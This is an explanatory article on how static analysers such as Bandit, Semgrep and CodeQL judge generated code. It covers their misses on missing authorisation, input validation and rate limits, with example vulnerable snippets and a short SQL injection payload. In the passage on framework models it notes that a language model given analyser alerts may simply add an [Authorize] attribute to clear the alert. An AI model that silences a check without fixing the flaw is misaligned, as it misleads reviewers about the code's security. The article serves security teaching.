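# What static analysis misses in machine-generated code

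## How does a static analyser decide that code is unsafe?

A static analyser is a program that reads source code without running it and reports places that may be insecure. The technique is also called static application security testing, or SAST. Software companies have used these tools for decades on code that people wrote, and many run them automatically whenever a developer submits a change. They now also run them on generated code, meaning code that a language model or coding agent wrote. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes two uses of static analysis on generated code. Researchers scan generated programs to measure how secure a model's output is, and engineers feed the alerts back to the model so that it can revise its work. Both uses depend on the accuracy of the analyser's reports, which it produces by applying rules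 that people wrote in advance.

A rule is a single pattern or query that the analyser checks code against. Most security rules carry a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Each weakness is a type of defect, such as SQL injection (CWE-89) or operating-system command injection (CWE-78). *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) uses the word "vulnerability" to mean an instance of a weakness that an attacker can exploit in a particular system to read data, tamper with it or put the system out of action.

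An analyser often cannot tell from the code alone whether an attacker could exploit what it found. The literature therefore has a weaker term, the security smell, which *SALLM* (Siddiq, Devareddy and Santos, 2024) defines as a common programming pattern that could result in a vulnerability but may not amount to one. *FRANC* (Siddiq, Casey and Santos, 2023) gives the example of MD5, an old function that condenses data into a short fingerprint and that attackers can now defeat. If a program uses MD5 to check whether a file was damaged during copying, an attacker gains nothing from the function's weakness. If a program stores its users' passwords as MD5 fingerprints, anyone who steals the table can try billions of guesses and see which ones match. A rule that matches calls to MD5 reports both programs. The call is a smell in both, but it is a vulnerability only in the one that stores passwords.

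### One flaw, three tools

SQL is the language programs use to query databases. An SQL injection happens when a program pastes a user's text into an SQL command and the database executes part of that text. This is an old mistake, and language models make it too. Siddiq, Casey and Santos asked GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, for a small database function. Copilot's top-ranked suggestion worked correctly but contained the flaw, while a safe version ranked seventh.

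The function below has the same flaw. It runs on AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running single functions in response to web requests. Lambda passes the request in as `event`, and `cursor` is a handle to an open database connection.

```python
def find_user(event, context):
    name = event["queryStringParameters"]["name"]
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '%s'" % name
    cursor.execute(query)
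    return cursor.fetchone()
```

When a visitor sends `anna`, the function returns Anna's record, but sending `' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that every row satisfies, so the function returns somebody else's record. The usual fix is a parameterised query, `cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = %s", (name,))`, which passes the command and the value to the database library separately, so the value cannot become part of the command.

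Bandit, a free analyser for Python, parses the file into an abstract syntax tree, in which each node is a piece of grammar such as a call, a string or an assignment. It then runs small checks on the nodes. The check for this flaw, *B608*, looks for a string that resembles an SQL statement and is used in a string-building operation, such as joining with `+` or formatting with `%`. Line 3 fits, so Bandit reports it. The result doesn't depend on where `name` came from. If the programmer replaced line 2 with `name = "anna"`, Bandit would still report line 3, although no visitor could then influence the query.

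Bandit also attaches a confidence level to each alert. For B608 the level is low by default and rises to medium when the string sits directly inside a call to `execute` or `executemany`. In `find_user` the string and the call are on separate lines, so the confidence stays low, though the code is just as dangerous. This matters because users filter alerts by confidence. Lunghi and colleagues kept only Bandit alerts with at least medium severity and medium confidence, which is a sensible way to reduce noise. With that filter, Bandit would report nothing about `find_user`.

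Semgrep searches for unsafe code using patterns that look like the code they match. In Semgrep's *Rule pattern syntax*, three dots match any sequence of arguments or statements, and a name starting with a dollar sign captures whatever code appears in its place. The pattern `requests.get(..., verify=False, ...)` finds calls to `requests.get` that turn off certificate checking, wherever the setting appears in the argument list. Semgrep matches parsed code, so it still finds these calls when the function is imported under another name or the constant is first stored in a variable.

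For injection flaws, Semgrep also offers taint analysis, which traces untrusted data through a program. According to Semgrep's *Taint analysis overview*, a taint rule must include patterns for sources, where untrusted data enters, and sinks, where it can do harm. The rule may also include sanitisers, which are functions it treats as making the data safe, and propagators, which are extra ways for taint to pass from one variable to another. Semgrep raises an alert whenever data from a source reaches a sink without passing through a sanitiser.

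The public registry has a Semgrep rule for this case, *python.aws-lambda.security.tainted-sql-string.tainted-sql-string*. Its source is the parameter `event` in any function whose parameters are `event` and `context`. Its sink is a string-building operation on text that starts with a word such as `select`, `insert` or `delete` and has an equals sign after it. In `find_user`, the taint passes from `event` to `name` and then into the string on line 3, so the rule fires. It would not fire if line 2 used a fixed name, a case Semgrep handles better than Bandit.

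The same rule can easily go wrong. If the programmer writes `WHERE name LIKE '%s'`, the string no longer contains an equals sign and the rule no longer matches, although the injection still works. If the programmer calls the first parameter `request`, which Lambda permits, the rule has no source. The rule names no sanitisers, so a program that cleans `name` properly with a custom function still gets an alert. If the programmer moves lines 3 and 4 into a helper function that takes `name` as an argument, the free edition of Semgrep misses the injection, because it follows taint only within a single function and tracking across functions is a paid feature.

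Before CodeQL, which GitHub maintains, runs any rules, an extractor turns the source code into a relational database, according to GitHub's *About CodeQL*. The database holds the syntax tree, a graph of the order in which statements can run, and a graph of how data moves through the program. The rules are queries against this database, written in a language designed for the purpose. In the data-flow graph, each node is something that carries a value when the program runs, and each edge means that a value may pass from one node to the next.

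GitHub's *About data flow analysis* distinguishes ordinary data flow, in which the value stays the same at each step, from taint tracking, which adds steps where a new value derives from an old one. Analysing `find_user` requires those added steps. The path runs from `event` to the element that line 2 reads out of it, then to `name`, through the `%` operation into `query`, and into the argument of `execute`. Ordinary data flow would stop at the `%`, because the finished string is a different value from `name`. Taint tracking continues, because whoever controls `name` controls part of the string. CodeQL can also follow such a path from function to function through the whole program, though this takes more time and computing power. When it finds a complete path, it reports every step, which makes the alert much easier to check than a line number alone.

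All of this still depends on lists that people have to write. Standard libraries often come without source code for an analyser to trace, so someone has to describe what each function does with its input. Someone also has to record which parts of a web framework deliver user data and which functions of a database library execute commands. GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* illustrates the flaw with Django, a popular web framework, where the visitor's text arrives as an argument taken from the web address. For `find_user`, CodeQL needs a corresponding entry in its libraries that marks the Lambda `event` as user data, because otherwise it has no starting point from which to trace the path.

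In the GitHub thread *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, a user reported that Bandit had flagged a function in a real project that pasted a contract name into an SQL string, while CodeQL had reported nothing. A CodeQL maintainer replied that building such a string is safe in itself. CodeQL raises an alert only if it finds a path along which user-controlled data enters the string and the string then reaches code that executes it. The user then supplied more of the code, which ran its queries through Pandas, a data-analysis library whose tables CodeQL did not model at the time. Bandit's alert therefore identified only a suspicious pattern, because it did not show that an outsider could choose the contract name. CodeQL's lack of an alert showed even less, because CodeQL would also have reported nothing if there had been a real attack path through Pandas.

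### Why every analyser approximates

Better lists would have helped in that case, but no list makes an analyser exact. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can correctly answer, for every program, a question about what programs do when they run, unless the answer is the same for all programs. One such question is whether a visitor's text can ever reach the database as a command. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2024) concludes that automated reasoning about software generally has to approximate. According to lecture notes from the University of Oregon, a designer can have any two of three properties: the analysis runs without human help, it always finishes, and its answers are exact. A tool that scans every code change has to run unattended and has to finish, so its designers give up exactness.

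An analyser's designer can choose whether it errs towards false alarms or missed flaws. If it raises an alert whenever it cannot rule out an attack, it will miss nothing but produce a great many false alarms. Reporting only what it can demonstrate makes its alerts credible, but it will then miss a lot. Semgrep's developers accept some of both errors. According to Semgrep's *data flow overview*, the engine produces false alarms because it treats every path through the code as possible, including paths that can never run. It misses flaws because it does not track individual elements of arrays and ignores the effects of `eval`, a function that runs text as code. It also skips any language feature it does not support and continues the scan without showing the user an error message.

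Rice's theorem doesn't explain most of the misses that matter, though. `find_user` is five lines long, and a competent reader can tell in a minute whether it is safe. The Lambda rule fails on `LIKE` because its author wrote it to require an equals sign. False alarms have ordinary causes too. BaxBench, a set of server-programming tasks that Lunghi and colleagues used, requires each server to listen on all network addresses so that the tests can reach it. One Semgrep rule flags that setting as dangerous, and this was the most frequent alert on those tasks. The rule is reasonable as general advice, but it matches the setting whether or not the task requires it.

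Despite these errors, static analysis has considerable advantages. It needs no running server, installed database or test inputs, and it is fast enough to use while somebody is still typing. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep after every line that a model generated, as long as the unfinished program could be parsed. Determinism is among the design principles of Semgrep's free edition, so scanning the same code with the same rules gives the same result, which a human reviewer cannot promise. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, notes in its guide *Source Code Analysis Tools* that the tools scale to large amounts of code, can run every night and point the developer to the exact file and line.

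Static analysers can also check code that tests never run. A test exercises only the paths that its inputs trigger, and even fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs, may miss some paths, as Hermann and colleagues note. An analyser can check an error handler that runs once a year as easily as code that runs on every request. Hermann and colleagues also point out that penetration testers, who attack a system on its owner's behalf, may overlook simple flaws that automated tools detect systematically. Analysers are very good at finding dangerous patterns that somebody has already described in a rule, but those rules cover some kinds of flaw much better than others. The 246 analysers that Hermann and colleagues surveyed detect 161 CWE types between them, but most concentrate on a few familiar kinds, chiefly injection and memory errors. A security check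 that the programmer left out seldom matches any pattern.

### Measuring the errors

To measure how often an analyser is wrong, researchers compare its results with a ground truth, which is an independent assessment of each program based on expert review, security tests, working exploits or mathematical proofs. In an invented example, 40 of 100 generated programs are insecure. The analyser flags 20 programs, of which 14 are insecure.

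| | Truly insecure | Truly secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 26 | 54 | 80 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Recall is the share of insecure programs that the analyser flags, here 14 of 40, or 35%. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are truly insecure, here 14 of 20, or 70%. Accuracy is the share of all programs for which the analyser's result matches the ground truth, here 68 of 100 (14 insecure and 54 secure), or 68%.

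The analyser's accuracy of 68% is only eight percentage points higher than the score from calling every program secure, which would be correct for 60 of the 100 programs but find no insecure ones. This baseline changes with the mix of programs. If only 10 in 100 were insecure, calling every program secure would score 90%.

Accuracy can even fall when an analyser catches more insecure programs. Suppose the makers loosen the rules, so that the analyser flags 60 of the programs, 30 of them correctly. Recall rises from 35% to 75%, and precision falls to 50%. Accuracy drops to 60%, the same as for the tool that finds nothing, although this version catches 30 of the 40 insecure programs. Whether the looser rules are better depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed flaw, and a team that checks alerts by hand will judge that differently from a bank that deploys generated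 code unread.

Counting by program can also overstate how many flaws the analyser finds. An alert on a harmless line counts as a correct flag if the program contains a real flaw somewhere else. With a recall of 35% by program, the analyser may therefore have located the actual flaw in fewer than 14 of the 40 flawed programs.

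## Why do missing validation and uneven rate limits go unreported?

Suppose a programmer fixes `find_user` by using the parameterised query. The injection rules in Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL then correctly find no match. But the function still returns any user's record to anyone who supplies a name, without checking whether they are allowed to see it. That is the intended behaviour in a staff telephone directory, but a serious vulnerability in a clinic's patient system.

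That absent step is a missing check, meaning a security step that the code should perform but does not. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the CWE catalogue, gives almost the same example in *CWE-862*, its entry on missing authorisation. A PHP function looks up an employee with a prepared statement, which protects it against SQL injection, but never checks that the person asking is allowed to see the record. In a second example, a bulletin board requires a password before it displays private messages, but then displays any message whose number the user requests, including messages addressed to other people.

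To report a missing check, a rule has to establish that the check is nowhere to be found. This takes much more information than finding one piece of dangerous code, as Bandit's B608 does. The rule's author must list the operations that require the check and every form the check can take, such as a call at the top of the function or a piece of middleware, which is code that a web framework runs before it passes a request to the function responsible (the handler). The tool then has to search every place where the check might be, including other files and configuration settings.

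The analyser misses a flaw if the operation is not on its list of things to protect, and it raises a false alarm on safe code if the form of the check is not on its list of protections. MITRE rates the effectiveness of automated static analysis for CWE-862 as "Limited", because tools have difficulty with custom authorisation schemes and because some functions are meant to be open to everyone. MITRE also classes the weakness as an omission that can occur during design. If the programmer implemented such a design faithfully, no particular line of the code is a mistake.

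### An order for minus three

Input validation means checking that data has an acceptable form and value before the program uses it. The function below belongs to a small online shop built with Flask, a Python web framework.

```python
@app.post("/order")
def order():
    quantity = int(request.form["quantity"])
    total = quantity * 20
    charge(current_customer(), total)
    return "Thank you"
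```

`int` converts the visitor's text to a whole number or raises an error, so it blocks SQL and shell commands. But it accepts negative numbers. If an item costs 20 euros, an order for minus three comes to minus 60 euros, and depending on how `charge` handles a negative amount, the shop may send money to the visitor.

Taint analysis could follow `quantity` from the request to `charge`, but it would normally raise no alert, because charging a customer is not on the usual lists of dangerous sinks. Adding it would not help much, since every shop charges amounts that depend on what customers type. The code is missing `if quantity < 1: abort(400)`, which would reject the request. On the same shop's stock-correction page, minus three would be a reasonable entry for three broken items, and the same check would be a bug. An age of 900 is a typing error in a patient record but a plausible value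 in a register of old churches.

All of this falls under CWE-20, improper input validation, in the catalogue. MITRE's *CWE-20* classifies the entry as a "Class", which is abstract enough to usually apply to any language or technology, and discourages people from assigning it to real vulnerabilities. MITRE's idea of validation includes consistency between separate pieces of data, ownership of the data, and "conformance to domain-specific rules, e.g. business logic", and no single pattern can cover all of these.

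Rule authors therefore cover small parts of CWE-20. GitHub's *Python queries for CodeQL analysis* lists 48 queries, five of them under CWE-20. Four concern badly written filters and patterns, such as a pattern that should accept only `www.example.com` but also accepts `wwwxexample.com`, because an unescaped dot matches any character. The fifth concerns cookies built from user input. None of the five would examine `quantity`. These queries may flag a faulty check but not a missing one, so a vendor could truthfully advertise coverage of CWE-20 using rules that let the order for minus three pass.

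### Four routes and one limit

A rate limit caps the number of requests that one client can make in a given time. Two CWE entries cover missing rate limits. CWE-307 concerns programs that let an attacker try password after password. CWE-770 is broader and covers any resource that a program hands out without, in the words of the vulnerability database GCVE, "any intended restrictions" on size or number. It is more concrete than CWE-20, and MITRE's *CWE-770* places it at the "Base" level, which is reserved for weaknesses described in enough detail to suggest specific methods of detection. But the word "intended" makes the weakness depend on what somebody wanted the program to do.

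The Flask service below has four routes, which are web addresses that each run a function. It uses Flask-Limiter, an add-on that counts requests from each network address. The line `@limiter.limit("5 per minute")` is a decorator, which changes the behaviour of the function beneath it.

```python
app = Flask(__name__)
limiter = Limiter(get_remote_address, app=app,
                  storage_uri="memory://")

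@app.post("/login")
@limiter.limit("5 per minute")
def login():
    return check_password(request.form)

@app.post("/reset")
def reset():
    return check_reset_code(request.form)

@app.get("/orders")
def orders():
    return search_orders(request.args["q"])

@app.get("/health")
def health():
    return "ok"
```

In 2024, researchers reported this pattern, a rate limit on the login route alone, in generated code. An attacker can easily get around the limit through the `reset` route, which accepts a six-digit code that the service emails to a user who forgot a password. If the code is valid for 15 minutes and the attacker can send 100 requests per second, they get 90,000 guesses at a million possible codes, a 9% chance of taking over the account. If `reset` had the same limit as `login`, they would get about 75 guesses from one address, a chance of roughly one in 13,000.

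An analyser could report every route without a rate-limit decorator, in this case `reset`, `orders` and `health`. The alert on `health` would be wrong. Load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, often call such a route every few seconds to check that the server is alive, and a limit of five requests per minute could make them stop using a working server. The alert on `orders` is debatable, since a search may be slow enough for an attacker to overload the database with repeated requests. Nothing in Python's grammar distinguishes the three routes. Their names help a human reader, and a rule could include a list of suggestive names, but `reset` might clear a game board in another program.

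The alert on `reset` could also be wrong. According to Flask-Limiter's *Configuration*, the setting `RATELIMIT_DEFAULT` applies a limit to every route that has no explicit limit. The programmer can also pass default limits when creating the limiter, as Flask-Limiter's introductory example does with 200 requests per day and 50 per hour. The hourly limit is stricter than the login route's five per minute, which allows 300 requests an hour. If the default is in a configuration file, `reset` has a limit that its source file doesn't show. The source file can also look safer than it is, because another setting, `RATELIMIT_ENABLED`, can switch off every limit, including the one on `login`.

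Many companies also put a gateway in front of their services, a server that receives all incoming traffic and can apply rate limits itself. Another team may run the gateway and keep its configuration in a different repository. A scan of the Flask service alone then doesn't include the setting needed to tell whether the alert is correct.

Even the limit on `login` may be weaker than it looks. Python web services usually run as several identical processes, called workers, to answer requests in parallel. The operator often sets their number in the start command, for example `gunicorn --workers 4 app:app`. The service above keeps its counts in memory, and Flask-Limiter warns that each process then has its own storage, so each worker counts only the login attempts that reach it. If an attacker's requests spread evenly, four workers can admit 20 attempts per minute, or 28,800 per day instead of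 7,200. The counts also disappear whenever a process ends.

*Changing the store*, a page in the manual for Quart-Rate-Limiter, a similar add-on for the related framework Quart, gives the same warning and recommends a shared store such as the Redis database. A rule could easily flag `memory://`, but the alert would be false for a service that runs as a single process, and the number of workers is set in a command outside the Python file.

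### A rule that finds missing limits

Despite these difficulties, CodeQL has a query that finds missing rate limits in JavaScript. GitHub's *Missing rate limiting* explains that handlers should not perform resource-intensive operations, such as accessing the file system, running an operating-system command or using a database, without limiting the rate of requests, because an attacker could overload the application. The query reports handlers that do such work with no rate limiter in front of them. GitHub labels the alerts with CWE-770, CWE-307 and the more general CWE-400, and includes the query in the standard set for code scanning.

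In CodeQL's JavaScript library, GitHub's *Class ExpensiveAction* defines the query's trigger as "a resource-intensive action being taken", so the query does not need to determine which routes are sensitive. An analyser can recognise such an action from the code if it has a model of the library that performs it.

Suppose the programmer rewrites the four routes for Express, a JavaScript web framework, and keeps the single limit on `login`. If `reset` looks up its code in a database that CodeQL models, and `orders` searches the same database, both routes should get an alert. The other two should not, because `login` has a limiter and `health` does no expensive work. The query would therefore give sensible results for all four routes without any information about what the service is for.

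However, the amount of work a route does is only a proxy for how sensitive it is. A route that checks a gift-card code against a short list in memory does almost no work, so it doesn't match the documented trigger, even though an attacker could guess codes there repeatedly. A route that reads the company's logo from disk does match, although there is nothing to guess.

The query also depends on a list of limiters, and GitHub's release notes record some of the gaps in that list. In April, according to GitHub's *CodeQL 2.25.3* (2026), the query began to account for limits on individual routes in Fastify, another JavaScript web framework. In August GitHub (2026) announced that version 2.26.3 recognised the package `@fastify/rate-limit` as a rate limiter. Before these changes, a programmer could limit a Fastify route correctly and still receive an alert. This can still happen to a programmer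 who writes a limiter by hand or relies on a gateway.

An overly generous limiter is harder to catch because the query checks only whether a limiter is present, not whether the programmer chose a suitable limit. In GitHub's example of correct code, a comment gives the maximum as five requests per minute, but the settings below it allow 100 requests per 15 minutes. A client could send all 100 in the first second. The difference hardly matters for the file server in the example, but it could matter on a route where people enter passwords or codes.

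GitHub rates the query's precision as "high", although its documentation gives no measured figure. The query shows that an analyser can report a missing check if somebody supplies a good trigger and a list of acceptable protections. CodeQL's list of Python queries contains no equivalent, so the Flask service would get no such alert. CodeQL 2.25.3 runs 496 security queries by default, covering 169 CWE types, but these totals are a poor guide to what it checks in any one language.

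A static analysis rule can check for missing rate limits in Python code. The security company Xygeni documents a detector called *Rate-Limit Absence*, and its suggested fixes include Flask-Limiter's decorator.

Missing authorisation is harder to detect this way. GitHub's *Missing function level access control* describes a query for CWE-862 in ASP.NET, Microsoft's web framework, that looks for sensitive actions, such as editing or deleting content, with no authorisation check. In one example, a `Delete` method has the attribute `[Authorize]`, which makes the framework require permission, but the neighbouring `Edit` method is flawed because it lacks the attribute. A companion query, GitHub's *Insecure Direct Object Reference*, covers actions that accept a record's ID without checking the user's right to that record, as in MITRE's bulletin board example.

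GitHub rates the precision of both authorisation queries as only "medium" and leaves them out of the default set, but it rates *Missing CSRF middleware* as "high" and runs it by default. That query looks for missing protection against cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send requests in the visitor's name. The ratings probably differ because programmers usually take rate limiters and forgery protection from published packages, which a rule author can list, while companies often write their own authorisation.

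One user complained on GitHub of false alarms on methods marked with `Function`, a custom attribute that checked the visitor's identity and permissions. The reply was that it was hard to see how the query could recognise such a system using general rules. The user's company could have described the attribute in one sentence, but the general rules contained no such description.

### Inferring the rule from the code

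An analyser without a description can sometimes learn from the program itself. Engler, Chen and colleagues argued in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001) that the biggest obstacle to finding bugs was knowing which rules a program should obey. They studied the operating systems Linux and OpenBSD. In a project as large as Linux, most rules had grown out of the uncoordinated work of hundreds or thousands of developers, who rarely wrote them down.

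Their simpler method looks for contradictions. One Linux driver tests whether the pointer `card` is null, meaning that it points to nothing, and then reads data through `card` in the branch that runs when it is null. The read is valid only if `card` isn't null, so either the test or the read must be wrong. The tool can report this conflict without any information about what the driver does.

The other method is statistical. It takes a template such as "<a> must be paired with <b>", fills the blanks with functions from the program, and counts how often the code follows each resulting rule. If a call that takes a lock is followed by a call that releases it in 999 of 1,000 cases, the exception is probably a bug. If two calls occur together only once, the pairing is probably a coincidence. The tool ranks violations by how likely they are to be bugs, and a developer reads down the list until the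 reports stop being useful. Engler and colleagues found hundreds of bugs in the two systems with six checkers built on these ideas.

A standard score for proportions shows how such a ranking can work. Suppose that *n* places in a program could follow a rule, *k* of them do, and *p* is the share one would expect by coincidence. The score is

z = (k/n − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

and it rises both with the share of places that follow the rule and with their number. The table takes *p* as one half for illustration. Variables *a* and *b* come from a small example in which Engler and colleagues ask whether a lock protects each variable.

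| Possible rule | Places that follow it | z |
|---|---|---|
| Release every lock that the code takes | 999 of 1,000 | 31.6 |
| Check ownership before changing a record | 9 of 10 | 2.5 |
| Hold the lock when using *a* | 3 of 4 | 1.0 |
| Hold the lock when using *b* | 1 of 3 | −0.6 |
| Limit requests to each Flask route | 1 of 4 | −1.0 |

Later researchers applied the idea to security checks. In the second row, nine of the ten handlers that change customer records first call a function that checks whether the visitor owns the record, so the tenth is worth reporting. The tool needs no prior description of that function, so it can handle even a home-made authorisation scheme. Some alerts will still be false, for instance if the tenth handler serves administrators who may change any record.

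The method gives the wrong answer for the Flask service. Only one route in four has a rate limit, so having no limit is normal and `login` is the exception. If the programmer deleted the remaining decorator, the method would have no limited route to learn from.

Tools that find missing checks by looking for inconsistencies are particularly likely to miss them in generated code. When hundreds of people write a system over many years, some of them will usually remember a check that others forget, and a tool can detect the difference. A language model that writes a whole service from one prompt may leave the check out of every handler, so the tool finds no inconsistency to report.

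A tool could look for the majority outside the program. Engler and colleagues note that a belief inferred from one function can apply to functions with the same interface in other programs. An analyser might examine thousands of web services, find that most limit password resets, and report the Flask service for not doing so. It would first have to work out that `reset` does the same job as differently named routes in other services. The comparison would also fail if most of the services came from models that omit the same check, because the omission would then be the majority practice.

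### Where the limit is one of principle

CodeQL reports nothing about the Flask service because it lacks the relevant rule. Its developers could adapt the JavaScript query by adding models of Flask's routes, the common Python database libraries, and Flask-Limiter's decorators and settings. The new query would miss the same kinds of cases as the original, but it would report `reset` and `orders` if both used a database it recognised.

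Other gaps would close if somebody wrote down what the code is supposed to do. A team could decide that every Flask route must carry either `@limiter.limit` or `@limiter.exempt`, the decorator that Flask-Limiter provides for routes without a limit. A simple rule can enforce that. It would report three of the four routes, and the programmer would probably limit two of them and mark `health` as exempt. The shop could also publish a description of its order form that gives `quantity` a minimum of 1, and an analyser could check whether the code enforces it. Somebody has to make these decisions and keep them up to date, and an analyser will enforce the stated minimum even if it is wrong.

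Even perfect rules would not remove this limit entirely. The repaired `find_user` can be identical in the staff directory and in the clinic, yet safe in one and insecure in the other. An analyser that reads only this code must return the same result both times, so it is wrong about one of them. Rice's theorem is not the obstacle, because even when everyone agrees on exactly what the function does, the code doesn't show whether it should do it. A human reviewer who received only the function would have the same problem.

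An analyser can find some of the missing information by reading more files. The number of workers may be in a deployment script, and the default limit in a configuration file. MITRE notes that a tool may be able to find authorisation settings in Apache web server configuration files. But sometimes the requirement isn't in any file. Y-Security's *CWE-770*, a security company's page on the weakness, gives the example of a bulletin board that is supposed to limit each user's daily posts, and calls automated static analysis inappropriate for detecting breaches of such a policy. If the board's owner records the limit somewhere, a tool can compare the code with it. Otherwise, an analyser can't determine whether the owner meant to let one user post a thousand times a day.

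## Why can a misused attribute or a weak check pass as a defence?

Suppose the owner of the online shop has the order page rewritten in C# with ASP.NET Core, Microsoft's current web framework. This time the code appears to validate the order.

```csharp
public class Order
{
    public int Quantity { get; set; }
}

public class OrderController : Controller
{
    [HttpPost]
    public IActionResult Create(Order order)
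    {
        if (!ModelState.IsValid)
            return BadRequest(ModelState);

        Charge(CurrentCustomer(), order.Quantity * 20);
        return Ok();
    }
}
```

Before `Create` runs, ASP.NET Core fills the `Order` object from the submitted form and records any errors in `ModelState`. The `if` statement rejects the order if `ModelState` contains errors, but an order for minus three still goes through. This is an ineffective check, a security step that is in the code but does not protect what it appears to.

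According to Microsoft's *Model validation in ASP.NET Core MVC and Razor Pages*, the errors in `ModelState` come from two steps. Model binding converts the form's text into C# values and reports an error if it can't, such as when somebody types a letter into a number field. Model validation then tests the values against rules that the programmer has attached to the class, usually as attributes, which are labels in square brackets. `Order` has no such rules, so the framework skips validation. The text `-3` converts to a whole number, so `IsValid` is true. A programmer who tries the form with the word "three" will see the order rejected and may well conclude that the validation works.

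The fix is to write `[Range(1, 100)]` above `Quantity`. Without the `if` statement, though, the framework would record that minus three is out of range and then run `Create` anyway. If the controller is marked `[ApiController]`, the framework rejects invalid requests automatically, and Microsoft calls the `if` statement unnecessary. A rule that required the statement everywhere would therefore raise false alarms.

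Some validation attributes do less than their names suggest. `[Required]` on `Quantity` would not reject a form that leaves the quantity out, because the server only tests whether the value is null, and an `int` is never null. The quantity would be zero, so the order would be free. `[Remote]` makes the visitor's browser check with the server whether a value is acceptable, such as whether a user name is still available. An attacker can send the form without a browser, so Microsoft tells programmers to repeat the check on the server. The rules for text fields can also depend on the project file. If it contains `<Nullable>enable</Nullable>`, ASP.NET Core by default treats an ordinary `string` property as required, even without an attribute.

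To flag the order page, an analyser would have to trace the parameter of `Create` to the `Order` class and find no validation rules on it. This means recognising every way of attaching one, including the company's own attributes. Such a check is feasible and would be useful, but `Order` would pass it with a single length limit on a comment field, even if `Quantity` had no validation.

### Too late, or in the wrong place

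The clinic's patient system offers its records to other programs through a web API. The programmer wants all traffic encrypted and adds an attribute for that purpose.

```csharp
[ApiController]
[Authorize]
[RequireHttps]
[Route("patients")]
public class PatientsController : ControllerBase
{
    [HttpGet("{id}")]
    public Patient Get(int id) => LoadPatient(id);
}
```

A partner hospital's program calls `http://clinic.example/patients/17`, with `http` instead of `https`, and sends its secret API key with the request. `RequireHttps` makes the server redirect the program to the encrypted address, but the key has already crossed the network unencrypted, and anyone listening can copy it. If the program follows the redirect, it may still get the record, so nobody notices that every call leaks the key.

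Galvan and Anderson warn in *Enforce HTTPS in ASP.NET Core* against using `RequireHttps` on web APIs that receive sensitive information, partly because API clients may not understand or obey redirects. They recommend that such a service either not listen for unencrypted requests or refuse them with an error. Like a redirect, the error comes after the data has left the client, but it stops a wrongly configured client from working, so somebody will look into it. The related HSTS header instructs clients to use only encrypted connections in future, but it takes effect only after a first successful encrypted visit, and phone and desktop apps generally ignore it.

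A rule could report every controller that has both `[ApiController]` and `[RequireHttps]`. The alert would be false if the server accepts only encrypted connections, because the attribute is then redundant but harmless. That setting may again be outside the code, in an environment variable or the start command. The analyser would also need information about who calls the service, since a redirect is part of the recommended setup for websites that people visit in a browser.

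In Flask, a check can fail because it is one line too high.

```python
@login_required
@app.get("/orders")
def orders():
    return all_orders()
```

Flask's *View Decorators* gives `login_required` as an example of a decorator. It replaces a function with a new one that sends visitors to the login page if they are not logged in. Python applies decorators from the bottom up, so the code above amounts to `orders = login_required(app.get("/orders")(orders))`. The inner call runs first and registers the original, unprotected function for the address `/orders`. `login_required` then creates the protected version, which gets the name `orders`. Flask never calls that version, so anyone can read all the orders without logging in.

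According to Flask's documentation, the route decorator should be outermost. Simpson (2019) explains in *combing decorators*, a reply on the Flask mailing list, that the route then receives the handler already wrapped by the other decorators. A careless test can hide the mistake of putting a login check above the route decorator. If the test calls `orders()` by name, it runs the protected version and passes, while real visitors get the unprotected one.

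An analyser can catch this fairly easily, because the syntax tree contains the decorators in order. The rule must encode that `app.get` registers whatever function it receives and that `login_required` is a security check. A rule that only looks for `login_required` somewhere above a function would accept the unprotected version.

### Framework models

An analyser usually gets this kind of information from a framework model, a mostly hand-written description of what a framework's functions, attributes and decorators do. GitHub's *CodeQL library for C#* has separate entries for ASP.NET Core's `HttpPost`, `HttpPut` and `HttpDelete` attributes, among many others. Language models now write some of these descriptions. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.1 (2026-07-15)* (2026) lists "LLM-generated" source and sink models for Apache POI, a Java library for office documents.

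CodeQL's query for missing authorisation in C# uses such a model. GitHub's *Module MissingFunctionLevelAccessControlQuery* lists a definition, `needsAuth`, which picks out methods that may need an authorisation check. Three other definitions look for a check in an attribute, in the method's code or in an XML configuration file. The query reports a method if `needsAuth` picks it out and the other three find no check.

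The query looks for signs of a check but doesn't establish whom the check lets in. `[Authorize]` alone admits every user who has logged in. If the shop puts it on a `Delete` method meant for administrators, every customer with an account can delete products, and the query raises no alert. When engineers feed alerts back to a language model, adding `[Authorize]` is the easiest way for the model to clear the alert, whether or not it is the right restriction.

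A missing model can cause false alarms as well as missed flaws. In *False positive*, alensiljak (2024) reports that the company with the home-made `Function` attribute got dozens of false alarms. The maintainers advised dismissing them. A year later michaelnebel (2025), a CodeQL contributor, extended the query to accept custom attributes derived from Microsoft's `AuthorizeAttribute`, so a company can now avoid such alarms by building its attribute on that one.

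However, that makes the model more likely to accept a faulty check. Suppose a programmer derives an attribute called `RequirePermission` and writes `[RequirePermission("delete-products")]`, but forgets to pass the permission's name on to the framework. The attribute then enforces only the login requirement it inherited. Its name and ancestry both suggest a working permission check, and an analyser that relies on the ancestry will accept it.

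Gaps in a tool's framework support can also hide flaws. According to GitHub, until July 2026 a part of CodeQL's Python library that identifies Flask applications missed those built on a project's own subclass of Flask's application class. A query that relied on it could miss routes in such a project, and the developers would see only that there were no alerts. CodeQL had a larger gap for C#. Its query for missing protection against cross-site request forgery did not support ASP.NET Core, which Microsoft released in 2016, until version 1.6.0 of the C# query package, according to GitHub's change log.

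### What the ASP.NET rules do catch

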